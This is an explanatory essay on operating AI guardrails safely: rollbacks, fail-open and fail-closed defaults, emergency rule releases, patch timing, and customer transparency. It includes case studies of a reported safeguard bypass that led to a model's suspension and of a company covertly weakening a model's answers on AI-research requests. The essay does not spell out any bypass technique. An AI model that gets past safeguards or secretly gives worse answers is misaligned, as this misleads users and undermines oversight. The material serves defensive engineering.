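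OpenAI's use of the system prompt is also worth copying. A new prompt could reduce the problem overnight, while replacing the model took a day because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

### Rolling back, step by step

The invented service can prepare its rollback as a written procedure with four steps:

1. **Stop the rollout.** The engineer on call stops all releases through the update channel, including ones that seem unrelated. This needs no second approval, because everyone simply keeps the rules they already have.
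2. **Restore the last good version.** The engineer restores the whole package, since the service tested its rules, thresholds and main model together. Finding the cause can wait. OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, and the company was still investigating them after the old model was back.
3. **Confirm that the servers loaded it.** Every server reports the version number and hash of the rules in its memory. Software then sends test prompts to each server from outside, in case its report is wrong. If the service has 2,000 servers and 1% of them keep the bad version, those 20 still handle 100,000 requests a day.
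4. **Repair the damage.** Staff look for everything the bad version did and reverse what they can.

The fourth step, repairing the effects of the bad change, is easy to forget because the charts already look normal. Suppose the service suspends any account with three flags in a day. With "kill" on the blocklist, a programmer who asked three times about killing a process would lose access, and removing the word would not restore the account. Staff also have to delete the wrong verdicts from the training data, or the next classifier will learn from them. If the fault let harmful requests through, the service can't take back the answers, but it can run the restored guardrail over the requests from that period and review the accounts that sent the most harmful ones.

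Detecting and undoing a bad change requires a record of which version of the rules and filters checked each request. Without one, a company may have to compensate every user. Anthropic reset usage limits for all Claude Code subscribers after three faulty changes, one of which had probably made some users reach their limits too soon.

### Giving old rules a new version number

The servers refuse lower version numbers to guard against replayed updates, so undoing a faulty version 813 of the blocklist means releasing the contents of version 812 as version 814. The servers can't make an exception for genuine rollbacks, because an attacker who replays version 812 sends the same bytes with the same valid signature.

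The signature on version 814 proves that the key holders chose to restore the old rules. Reviewers don't need to reread every entry, since software can check that the files in both packages have the same hashes. Servers that never received version 813 also move to 814, so the whole service runs one version.

A faulty rule may be discovered at 3 a.m., when two of the three key holders are asleep. To avoid waiting for them, the holders could sign version 814, which restores the previous rules, at the same time as 813 and store it unpublished. If 813 works, the next ordinary release is 815, and any server that has loaded 815 will reject 814. Someone who stole the stored package could at most return the service to the rules before 813. They would also need the snapshot and timestamp keys, and would have to act before the package expired. The holders should not prepare this package when 813 closes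 a serious gap, because publishing 814 would reopen it.

### The Sophos update that blocked its own repair

A rollback can fail even when the package is right and its signatures are valid. On September 19, 2012, the British security company Sophos released a detection rule that mistook software updaters for malware, including the updater in its own antivirus program. Sophos issued a correction the same evening, but The Register's *Sophos antivirus classifies its own update kit as malware* (2012) reports that on many computers the antivirus program had already quarantined the updater, which then couldn't fetch the correction.

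iTnews' *Sophos pins anti-virus bug on human error* summarizes the company's own investigation. An analyst had coded the rule incorrectly. Sophos had a 12-step testing procedure, but a reviewer missed the error, somebody misread the test results, and the test environments didn't match. The company's main call centers received ten times their normal number of calls.

AusCERT, an Australian security organization, passed on Sophos's instructions for computers that couldn't update. Administrators had to turn off the scanner that checks files as people open them, download the fix, and turn the scanner back on, so the computers lacked that protection during the repair. One administrator told The Register that staff still had to go to every affected machine to clear its quarantine.

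Customers who had set the program to delete or move suspicious files were worse off. An IT worker at a medical facility wrote on the SANS Internet Storm Center's website that the program had deleted a file the patient records software needed to start. Sophos told such customers to check all their applications, because some that seemed to work might no longer update.

Sophos also published a repair script for administrators to run by hand, and revised it several times. The notes in Sophos' *FixUpdate v6.1* list better detection of the affected applications among the changes. Some computers at Toronto Metropolitan University, then named Ryerson, still had not recovered on November 16, more than eight weeks after the fault, according to the university's *Update to the Sophos Anti-Virus issue* (2012).

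Some volunteers who looked after computers for the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints had an easier time. One volunteer reported in the forum thread *Sophos False Positives 9/19/2012* (2012) that a separate support program on the computers offered the repair as a download. This worked on several machines, presumably because the faulty rule had not affected that program.

A company can look for this weakness in advance by listing everything a repair would use and checking whether a bad update could change or stop any of it. If it could, the repair may fail when the company needs it. At Sophos, the repair used the updater, which the detection rules could quarantine. CrowdStrike's repair used the computers' network connections, but the computers had crashed. So the recovery route must not depend on the thing being updated.

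At the invented service, a small separate program should therefore fetch the rules and keep the last good package on each server's disk. It should never pass the package through the guardrail, because detection rules quote attacks and the guardrail could block a correction to its own rules. If engineers use the company's assistant to investigate incidents, they also need access to a model outside that guardrail, because a rule that blocks everyone would block them too.

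A second route also gives attackers another way in, so the separate program must check signatures and version numbers as the normal one does. Engineers should use the route regularly, perhaps by rolling back a harmless change once a month. Otherwise they may not discover a problem, such as an expired password, until an outage.

### When a guardrail or its update fails

Until engineers finish a rollback, the servers need a default behavior. They can fail open and let requests through, fail closed and block them, or fail stale and keep using the last good rules.

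Suppose the invented service's guardrail stops working for ten minutes. If it fails open, about 350 requests that it would normally flag reach the model. If it fails closed, it blocks about 69,000 requests, with 199 ordinary requests blocked for each one it would have flagged. Failing closed is therefore worthwhile only if letting through a request it would have flagged does more harm, on average, than refusing 199 ordinary ones, which is plausible for help with weapons but not for rude jokes.

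If an update fails but the guardrail still works, the service can avoid this choice by keeping the guardrail running on the old rules. The service then lacks only the protection the update would have added. For the maintenance-mode rule, that would let through about two harmful requests in ten minutes.

The right default depends on the rule:

| Rule | If its update fails | If the guardrail stops working |
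|---|---|---|
| Blocklist for minor harms | Fail stale | Fail open, and check the recorded requests later |
| Classifier for weapons and other severe harms | Fail stale, with an alarm | Fail closed, or send all requests to a weaker model |
| System prompt | Fail stale | Fail closed, because nobody has tested the model without its instructions |
| Check on an AI agent's payments or deletions | Fail stale | Fail closed, because the action can usually wait |

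If staff discover that an exemption is dangerous but the update removing it fails, servers that fall back on their earlier rules will keep applying the exemption. Each exemption should therefore have an expiry date, after which the servers apply the stricter rule without needing an update. A new server has no earlier rules to fall back on, so its installation package should include a recent set.

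Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service fails open, meaning that a request still completes without filtering if the filter is down or can't finish in time, according to the *Content filtering overview*. The response has the same status code as a normal success, but its filter results contain an error with the message "The contents are not filtered". Microsoft advises developers to check for this error. A developer who doesn't may unknowingly show users unfiltered answers.

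Developers can make their application fail closed by discarding any answer that comes with the error. An application that displays text as the model writes it would have to hold the text back until it had checked for the error. Failing open when the filter is slow also gives attackers a reason to look for requests that take a long time to filter, so developers should watch how often the error appears and which accounts trigger it.

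Failing closed can also end in lost protection. In 2022, some Microsoft Exchange administrators turned off a malware scanner because it was holding up their email. A single fault can also affect a company's systems in different ways. Cloudflare's faulty file in November 2025 crashed newer servers, while older ones kept running and gave every visitor the same wrong score.

### Reopening the gap

Undoing a safety rule also removes the protection it provided. If Anthropic had responded to complaints about Fable 5's new classifier in July 2026 by restoring the old one, the bypass that led to the government's order would have worked again.

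Some blocking of harmless requests is deliberate. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but close enough to dangerous ones that its classifiers block them anyway. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The team that monitors flag rates needs to know about such decisions, or it may roll back a rule that is working as intended.

Anthropic chose to narrow its biology rule and kept the old one in force until the new one was ready. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the new wording, and checked that the retrained classifier would still generally block harmful requests and professional research with possible dangerous uses. As a result, people with ordinary health questions had to wait until August for Fable 5's answers.

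A detection rule takes much less time to narrow. Suppose the maintenance-mode rule blocks 300 harmful requests a day but also 2,000 from technicians asking about industrial machines. An analyst needs an hour to correct the pattern, and the short staged release takes another 20 minutes. Removing the rule for those 80 minutes lets about 17 harmful requests through, while leaving it on blocks about 110 requests from technicians. Removing it makes sense if the attack produces rude jokes, but not if it produces instructions for weapons.

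If the service removes the rule, it can still run the rule in shadow mode, provided the rule doesn't crash anything. Staff could then use the recorded verdicts to see which requests were using the gap, and suspend the accounts of people who were clearly repeating the attack.

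## Releasing an emergency change

While a known attack still works, more harmful requests get through with every hour spent testing the fix. But skipping tests makes the fix more likely to do damage, perhaps by blocking legitimate users or crashing the guardrail. The invented service should decide in advance which tests it can skip, because its engineers won't have time to argue about it during an attack.

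### When to apply a security patch

System administrators face a similar choice when a software company releases a patch, which is a correction for a security flaw. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, analyzed how long they should wait. The risk of installing a faulty patch falls over time, because other people install it first and report problems. The risk of a break-in rises, at least initially, as attack tools spread. Administrators should patch at the earliest time *t* when

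*p*fail(*t*) × *e*recover + *e*patch ≤ *p*breach(*t*) × *e*breach

The left side is the chance that the patch is faulty times the cost of recovering from it, plus the cost of installing it. The right side is the chance of a break-in times the cost of recovering from it.

Beattie and colleagues examined 136 flaws from 1999 to 2001 in CVE, a public catalog of security flaws. Software makers had patched 112 of them and later revised or withdrew 20 of the patches, or 18%. Half of the faults in these 20 patches came to light within 17.5 days, but one took 500 days. The chance that a fault would still turn up dropped noticeably after about 10 days and again after 30, so the researchers suggested that administrators who couldn't estimate the risk of a break-in patch at one of those times.

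Those waiting times are too old and too long for an AI service, where users can copy an attack within hours. Waiting alone also reveals little, because nobody else will try the service's new rule first, so its own staff have to use the time to test it.

### A formula for the best delay

The following formula is a simplified illustration with invented numbers, and does not come from Beattie and colleagues. Suppose the service measures all harm in units, with one unit equal to the harm from one typical harmful answer. The open gap causes *h* units of harm an hour, and a bad change would cause *C* units in total. The chance that an untested change is bad is *p*. After *t* hours of testing, the chance falls to *p* × exp(−*t*/*τ*), where *τ* is the time it takes for testing to reduce the chance to about 37% of its starting value. The expected harm is then:

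*H*(*t*) = *ht* + *pC* × exp(−*t*/*τ*)

The first part grows with every hour of delay, while the second shrinks. The total is lowest when another moment of testing would prevent exactly as much harm as the open gap causes in that moment. This happens at:

*t* = *τ* × ln(*pC* / (*hτ*))

With *p* = 0.1, *C* = 1,000, *h* = 5 and *τ* = 6 hours, the formula gives 6 × ln(100/30), or about 7.2 hours. By then the chance of a bad change is 3%. If the gap causes 50 units of harm an hour, the logarithm is negative, so the service should release the change at once. The table also includes the maintenance-mode attack, which produces 300 harmful answers a day:

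| Harm from the gap per hour | Best delay | Expected harm if released at once | Expected harm at the best delay | Expected harm after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.9 hours | 100 | 23 | 26 |
| 5 | 7.2 hours | 100 | 66 | 122 |
| 12.5 (maintenance mode) | 1.7 hours | 100 | 97 | 302 |
| 50 | None | 100 | 100 | 1,202 |

Staff don't need exact numbers. If they estimate 5 units an hour and the true figure is 10, they will test for 7.2 hours instead of the optimal 3.1, which raises the expected harm by only about 13%.

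Faster tests help much more. If automation cuts *τ* from 6 hours to 30 minutes, it is worth testing for 42 minutes even during the attack that causes 50 units of harm an hour, and the expected harm falls from 100 to 60. Reducing the damage from a bad change also helps. If a narrow rule and a quick rollback cut *C* from 1,000 to 300, the service can release the fix for the 5-unit attack immediately, with an expected harm of 30.

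The formula leaves out several things. The harm from a gap is rarely constant, because a popular post can multiply the number of attackers overnight. Tests don't reduce risk smoothly. The first few minutes of testing reveal most crashes and most patterns that match everything, but some faults appear only with real users. The formula also assumes that the fix works. If attackers can get around it within an hour by rewording their requests, releasing it early gains little. An average is also a poor guide when a single answer could help someone build a weapon.

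It also leaves out the option of switching off a feature or a whole model to close the gap immediately while staff test a proper fix. Beattie and colleagues left this out too, because they considered only services that an organization had to keep running. Switching off a model stops the attack, but legitimate users can't use the model until the tests are finished.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

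Anthropic had to switch off two models in June 2026. It had released Fable 5 on June 9, along with Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Only a small group of trusted partners could use Mythos 5, for defensive cybersecurity work.

That week, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call scheduled about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day.

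Accounts of Friday, June 12, differ. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, an official said the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. Eastern call that gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details.

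The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone by about 10 p.m.

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday to meet officials, but the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday, according to Herrera and Nolan. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that on June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, 19 days after the suspension.

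By then, Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new safety classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. When Fable 5 blocks a request, it tells the user and passes the request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tested both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

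The 99% figure covers only the technique that Amazon reported, so it is weak evidence of how the classifier handles other attacks. Anthropic did not say how many more harmless coding and debugging requests the classifier flags. It promised to reduce these false positives but set no date.

It's also hard to tell how long the fix itself took, because Anthropic's account doesn't separate the technical work from the negotiations. In 2025, the company had built and evaluated a retrained classifier in less than three hours, although deploying it could take days.

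The government also obtained promises about future models. *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, work with the government on standards and releases, and report malicious activity.

### Whether the suspension was proportionate

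Anthropic argued that a narrow potential bypass was no reason to recall a model that hundreds of millions of people could use. It said that if the government applied the same standard to every company, almost none could release a new model. Anthropic later reported that several less capable models, including ones from other companies, could produce the results in Amazon's report.

The government blamed Anthropic's response to the warning more than the bypass itself. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of refusing to fix the problem. Sacks called the issue serious but said it "should be easily resolved". *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Fox Business, 2026) cites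 a source close to Anthropic who said that the company had never refused to fix anything and had received no details in the first call.

The two sides also disagree about how much the bypass exposed. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic denies this. A senior White House official said the National Security Agency (NSA) had verified Amazon's findings, according to We Got This Covered, a website that drew on reporting by Politico.

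Officials may have had other reasons to act. Albergotti's source said the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this when discussing the bypass with the company. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5's release. If these concerns influenced the order, a better classifier could have resolved only part of the dispute.

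Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report because Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government had reacted far more strongly than the findings warranted. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter against the controls. They argued that other models already offered similar abilities, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Senator Mark Warner accepted that such controls might sometimes be justified, but wanted a transparent process with consistent standards.

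Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under President George W. Bush, saw the episode as an example of "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. Sources told Axios that fast-moving technology and clashing personalities had led the government to hastily use a blunt instrument (*They screwed us*, 2026).

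In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris also objects to the replacement classifier, arguing that it pushes defenders onto a weaker model for everyday work while attackers can use foreign or downloadable models. Most organizations that need the help will never qualify for Mythos, so they can't use it to avoid the classifier.

The public evidence suggests that the bypass posed little additional danger. Anthropic named the other models it had tested, and Moussouris reached a similar conclusion, although both assessments depend on a report that the public can't check. The officials quoted in the press gave no comparable technical detail. On June 12, however, the officials' main reassurance came from Anthropic, which wanted to keep its model on the market. That might have justified a suspension of a day or two while independent experts checked the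 report, but 19 days is much harder to justify on the basis of the bypass alone.

CNAS proposed that the government set up a standing process to collect reports of new bypasses in one place, assess their severity and match its response to the danger. CAISI and the NSA would also meet AI companies every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders had the advantage.

### Setting up an emergency path

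The invented service needs an emergency path, a faster route for urgent changes with fewer checks beforehand and a compulsory review afterward. It should write down in advance what counts as an emergency, because almost any problem can look like one under pressure.

Anthropic's proposed scale for rating bypasses would be a good starting point. It measures how much capability a bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of harmful task it unlocks, how little effort an attack takes, and how easily people can find the technique. The maintenance-mode paragraph would score high on the last two, because anyone can find it online and paste it. Whether it is an emergency depends mostly on what the assistant then reveals. For the most severe bypasses, Anthropic plans to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms their severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor the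 main reporting channels around the clock.

One named person on each shift should decide whether to use the emergency path, with a deputy as backup. Officials told Fox Business that, during the calls on June 12, Anthropic had said Amodei was at a wellness retreat and out of reach. A source close to the company denied that there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. A company can avoid this kind of confusion by giving regulators and major partners the on-call number and giving whoever answers the authority to act.

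The decision-maker can postpone some checks but never skip the quick ones:

| Check | Ordinary detection rule | Emergency detection rule |
|---|---|---|
| File format and permitted values | Before release | Before release |
| Loading the rule in the real screening program | Before release | Before release |
| Replay | A full day's traffic before release | 30,000 stored harmless prompts before release, and the day's traffic afterward |
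| Approval by a second person | Before release | Before release, by someone on call |
| Digital signatures and version number | Before release | Before release |
| Staged rollout | 10 minutes at 1% and 10 minutes at 10% | 2 minutes at 1% |
| Reading changed verdicts, and results by language and customer | Before release | Within 24 hours |

With good automation, the emergency checks might take 15 minutes, mostly for the second person to read the rule. An attack that causes 50 units of harm an hour would cause about 12 in that time, compared with the 100 expected from releasing an untested change. If the new rule ran on 1% of requests for two minutes, it would check about 140. If it blocked all of them, the engineers would know to stop the release. A full release would have blocked about 14,000 requests by then.

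Getting enough signatures could take longer than the tests. The service usually needs two of its three key holders to sign, and 2.8% of the time it can't get both signatures. It could give emergency keys to five people on call and require any two to sign, which would reduce the failure rate to about 0.05%. The servers should accept these keys only for rules that add blocking and expire within 24 hours.

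Someone who stole two emergency keys could still block legitimate users for a day. The software should therefore alert the decision-maker if an emergency rule blocks far more requests than expected. It shouldn't switch the rule off automatically, because an attacker could then remove the protection by sending thousands of matching requests.

An emergency rule should be as narrow as possible, such as a pattern that matches only the exact wording of the attack. It will miss reworded versions, but it is less likely to block harmless requests while staff work on a better fix. Its owner should get a warning 12 hours before it expires, since the gap will reopen if nobody acts. Keeping the rule beyond one renewal should require the ordinary tests and approvals, so that a hasty rule doesn't become permanent by default.

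If a narrow rule can't stop the attack, the service could send all requests on the affected subject to a weaker model, and suspend the main model only if that fails. Staff need to test both steps in advance, because Cloudflare's engineers caused an outage in December 2025 by applying an off switch to a type of rule they had never used it on.

Keeping a new rule secret can also save time, because attackers find it harder to probe. But users then can't tell why the assistant is behaving differently. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with some undisclosed safeguards so it could ship quickly, and soon apologized for doing so in a statement quoted by Willison (2026).

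An attacker may fake an emergency, perhaps by posing as an executive who urgently needs an exemption, so the emergency path should never let staff loosen a rule. If a bad rule is blocking everyone, staff can use the rollback procedure, which can only restore an earlier version. They should also confirm urgent requests by calling the requester back on a number they already have.

### Reviews and rehearsals

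Someone who wasn't involved should review each emergency change within two working days. The reviewer checks how many attacks and harmless requests the rule blocked, compares those numbers with the forecast, and decides whether to delete, replace or keep the rule. The reviewer should also judge whether the situation was really an emergency. If six of the service's 60 daily changes use the emergency path, either the ordinary process is too slow or people are avoiding it.

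The team should rehearse about four times a year, at least once at night. It can release a harmless rule that blocks a made-up phrase and measure how long the rule takes to reach every server. Some rehearsals should begin with a false report, so the decision-maker practices leaving the rules alone. In another, a caller who claims to be a government official could demand the model's removal within 90 minutes and give no details. The team would have to confirm the caller's identity, ask for enough evidence to reproduce the problem, and work out whether a narrower measure would be enough.

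## Letting customers and outsiders check what changed

Almost all the checks so far take place inside the company. Suppose a hospital uses the invented service's assistant to answer patients' questions, and the assistant suddenly stops discussing overdoses. The hospital's staff can see that the answers have changed, but they can't see the approvals, tests or digital signatures behind the new classifier.

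The hospital might want four things, and the service could provide any one of them without the others:

| Need | What the hospital could do with it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a change | Warn its staff and rerun its own tests | Whether the notice is complete |
| The power to stay on an old version | Finish testing before it switches | Whether the service really leaves the old version alone |
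| Proof of what is running | Confirm that the published rules are the ones in use | Whether those rules are any good |
| Outside audit | Rely on someone independent who has read the secret rules | Changes after the auditor has left |

### The hidden safeguards in Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic learned how strongly users feel about being told when a safeguard affects their answers. When Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity or biology classifiers flagged a request, a weaker model answered instead and the user was told. For requests about developing advanced AI models, Fable 5 would still answer, but less well, and the user would not be told. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original passage describing this policy from the model's system card, a 319-page document about its tests and safeguards.

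According to the passage, Anthropic could do this by altering the prompt, shifting the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, or adding a small set of specially trained weights. Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations. At the invented service, 0.03% would be 3,000 requests a day.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the company introduced the restriction because it worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Anthropic explained why it hid the restriction in a statement that appears in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. People can probe a visible safeguard, for example by rewording a request until the notice disappears, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard could be narrower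 and ready sooner, with very few false positives.

Objections began within hours of the release. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, as calling the hidden loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that companies use AI safety as an excuse for monopolistic behavior. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai objected to the restriction itself, because Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else.

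Hidden weakening also makes mistakes very hard to find. A researcher who gets a poor answer may blame their own question or give up on a good idea. Suppose Fable 5 normally solves 80% of a researcher's test problems and a hidden safeguard reduces this to 70%. The researcher would first have to suspect that something was wrong, then test about 290 problems with the safeguard active and 290 without it to detect the drop with the same 5% significance and 80% power as in a staged rollout.

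On June 10, the day after the release, Anthropic said it would make the safeguards visible. It apologized, saying, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Flagged requests would now go openly to Claude Opus 4.8. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that the company kept the restriction, partly because it did not want Claude to help foreign adversaries improve their AI chips. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction.

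Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. That fits its earlier explanation, since a filter that is hard to evade usually has to block more harmless requests that resemble the ones it targets. The company didn't estimate the increase, so outsiders can't tell how much the change affected users. Visible blocking was still the better choice, even if it affected more people, because users can report a false positive they can see and take the question to another model.

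### What a useful notice contains

Users need to know when a guardrail affects their request. Anthropic's system card now describes how this works for Fable 5. In the web, desktop and mobile apps, users learn which model answered. Programs that call the model directly get a refusal with a reason and a category. If the developer has chosen automatic fallback, the response instead records the switch to another model. A hospital's software could count refusals by category and raise an alarm if one category suddenly became common.

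Business customers also need notice of changes to the rules themselves. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) covers a public notice of this kind from August. The notice was specific enough to be useful. It stated that the model would block far fewer biology questions but that virology and toxicology remained restricted, so a toxicologist could tell that there was no point in retrying blocked questions.

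The invented service makes 60 changes a day, too many to email customers about each one. It could send one daily summary and a separate message to any customer whose own flag rate is likely to change noticeably. Each entry would give the time, the kind of rule, the subjects and languages it affects, the expected number of extra flags, and a way to report mistakes. It should leave out the exact pattern, which would help attackers. Notice of an emergency rule should wait until the rule has reached every server, since an earlier message would reveal a gap that was still open on some servers.

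A company should also keep every old version of its notices online so that customers don't have to depend on someone else's copy. In the June 11 entry of its system card's changelog, Anthropic says that it replaced its description of the hidden safeguards. The card no longer includes the original wording, but the blogger Willison had already quoted it.

A list of documentation changes is not enough to show customers what changed in a service, because the service and its manual can each change without the other. AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide* has a feed that customers can subscribe to. One entry, for example, records a correction to a page that had wrongly said users could not turn off a model's adaptive thinking.

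### Staying on an old version

Software developers call it pinning when they choose one version of a component and keep it until they decide to move. Three large suppliers offer different amounts of control over their guardrails:

| Service | What a customer can pin | What may still change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | A numbered copy of a guardrail's settings | Possibly the classifiers that apply the settings |
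| OpenAI's moderation model | A dated version of the model | The model behind the name "latest" |
| Microsoft Foundry | No numbered versions, but customers can keep a separate guardrail under its own name | Any guardrail that someone edits in place |

Amazon Bedrock, which gives businesses access to models from several companies, has the clearest system. AWS's *CreateGuardrailVersion* describes a command that saves a guardrail's current settings as a numbered snapshot. The customer's application calls that version while staff keep editing a working draft. AWS's *Deploy your guardrail* (2026) adds that customers can compare versions in a test window and switch between them. But permissions for a guardrail apply to all of its versions, so a company can't use them to protect only the version its live application calls.

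The snapshot covers the customer's settings. Amazon runs the classifiers that interpret those settings, in either a Classic or a Standard tier. According to AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies*, customers can decide when to move to the newer Standard tier, and they have good reason to wait if they tuned their thresholds for Classic and haven't retested them. AWS does not promise on that page that the classifiers within a tier will stay the same, so a careful customer would run a fixed set of prompts every day, even against a pinned version.

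OpenAI lists a snapshot of its *omni-moderation* model from September 26, 2024, which customers can use to keep the filter's behavior consistent, or they can call the "latest" version. OpenAI says in its moderation guide that it plans to upgrade the underlying model continuously, so customers who set their own thresholds may need to recalibrate them. Developers add this model to their own applications, so pinning a snapshot does not affect the safeguards that OpenAI runs on its own models.

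Microsoft's guide to Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, describes guardrails that customers edit in place. A newly assigned guardrail takes effect immediately. A customer can imitate pinning by creating a new guardrail for each change, with a number in its name, and never editing the old ones. Programs can also name a guardrail in each text request, which overrides the one set for the model. This makes it easy to try a new version on a few requests, but a programmer could also select a weaker guardrail without changing the official settings.

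Customers should pin the main model as well as the filter, because Shire and Kim found that a model update can change how many requests are flagged even when the filter's threshold is frozen.

A supplier can't let every customer pin every rule to an old version, because attackers can be customers too. If the invented service let customers stay on last month's rules, anyone who wanted to use the maintenance-mode paragraph could choose those rules. The service could let the hospital delay ordinary changes for 30 days but give every customer new rules against severe harms immediately. But if customers are spread across ten old versions, engineers have to test each emergency rule with all ten.

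### What Grok's published prompts reveal

After the unauthorized prompt change in May 2025, xAI said it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub. In the statement printed by VentureBeat, the company invited the public to review "every prompt change that we make to Grok".

Publishing a prompt lets readers see which instructions the company is willing to defend, and lets journalists compare versions when Grok's answers change. Employees may also hesitate to add a line that thousands of strangers will read. Because a prompt is only a page or two of ordinary language, readers can spot an instruction that favors the owner's opinions without access to the model.

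But the file on GitHub and the text on xAI's servers are separate copies, so an employee could change the live prompt without updating the public one. Other parts of the system can also add text before the model receives the prompt, as a code update did in July 2025. And xAI can change Grok's answers through further training without changing the prompt.

GitHub's history is also weaker evidence than it looks. The owner of a repository can rewrite its history, and the dates on changes come from the author's computer. Only someone who happened to save an earlier copy could prove that the history had changed.

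Asking the chatbot doesn't reliably show what changed either. VentureBeat reports that when a user asked Grok about the May incident, its answer attributed it to a "rogue employee". A language model has no special knowledge of who edited its instructions, and its answer may just repeat what people were posting at the time. It can sometimes recite its system prompt, which may reveal a hidden line, but it can also omit or invent lines.

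### Public logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

A company can make its record of changes much harder to falsify by putting the hash of every released package in a tamper-evident public log. Anyone can then check that a package is in the log and that the company has not altered or removed earlier entries.

Suppose the log has four entries, for versions 811 to 814 of the invented service's blocklist. The log's software hashes each entry, then pairs the hashes and hashes each pair. It then hashes the two results together to get a single root hash, which would change if any entry changed. The company signs and publishes this root hash.

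To prove that version 813 is in the log, the company supplies the hash of 814 and the combined hash of 811 and 812. The hospital hashes its own copy of 813, combines that hash with the hash of 814, and combines the result with the hash for 811 and 812. If the final hash matches the published root, version 813 is in the log.

Each additional hash in a proof doubles the number of entries the log can hold, so 20 hashes per proof are enough for 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, entries. At 32 bytes each, 20 hashes take up 640 bytes, less than a short email. The invented service would add about 21,900 entries in its first year, so 15 hashes per proof would be enough.

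A similar proof shows that today's log still begins with all of yesterday's entries. But the company could keep two logs, one for the hospital and one for everybody else. Independent organizations can prevent this by acting as witnesses. They check that each new root extends the last one they saw, then sign it. The hospital's software accepts only roots with enough of these signatures. Chrome and other browsers already rely on public logs to expose false website certificates.

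The log still doesn't show what the servers are running, so a dishonest company could log version 813 and run something else. Some processors can help by signing a statement about the software that a server has loaded. Apple uses this approach in Private Cloud Compute, a system it announced in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for its phones. A phone sends its data only to a server that can prove it is running software from Apple's public log.

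The invented service could use the same method without reapproving its whole program for every new rule. The processor would confirm which screening program was running, and that program would reject any rule or prompt whose hash was missing from the log. Customers would still have to trust the processor's maker and know that no other program changed their requests on the way to the model. Building such a system is a large project, but a company could start a simple log in a few weeks.

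### Checking rules that must stay secret

A log can hold the hash of a secret rule without revealing the rule. But if the rule is short, such as a one-word blocklist entry, an attacker can hash every word in the dictionary and look for a match. The company should add a long random number to each rule before hashing it, and keep that number secret until it publishes the rule. The log would also reveal when the company releases an update, so the company might add entries in hourly batches.

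In 2021, Apple designed a way to audit a secret list. The list held hashes of known images of child sexual abuse, and Apple planned to check photos against it as users uploaded them to iCloud, its online storage service. The hashes were meant to match an image even after someone resized it. Users could not see the list, and critics feared that a government would force Apple to add political images.

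Apple planned to include a hash only if at least two child safety organizations, under different governments, had submitted it independently. Every user would get the same encrypted list of hashes as part of the operating system. Apple would publish the list's root hash, and users could compare it with the one on their device. An auditor could confirm, without seeing any images, that the list contained only entries the organizations had in common.

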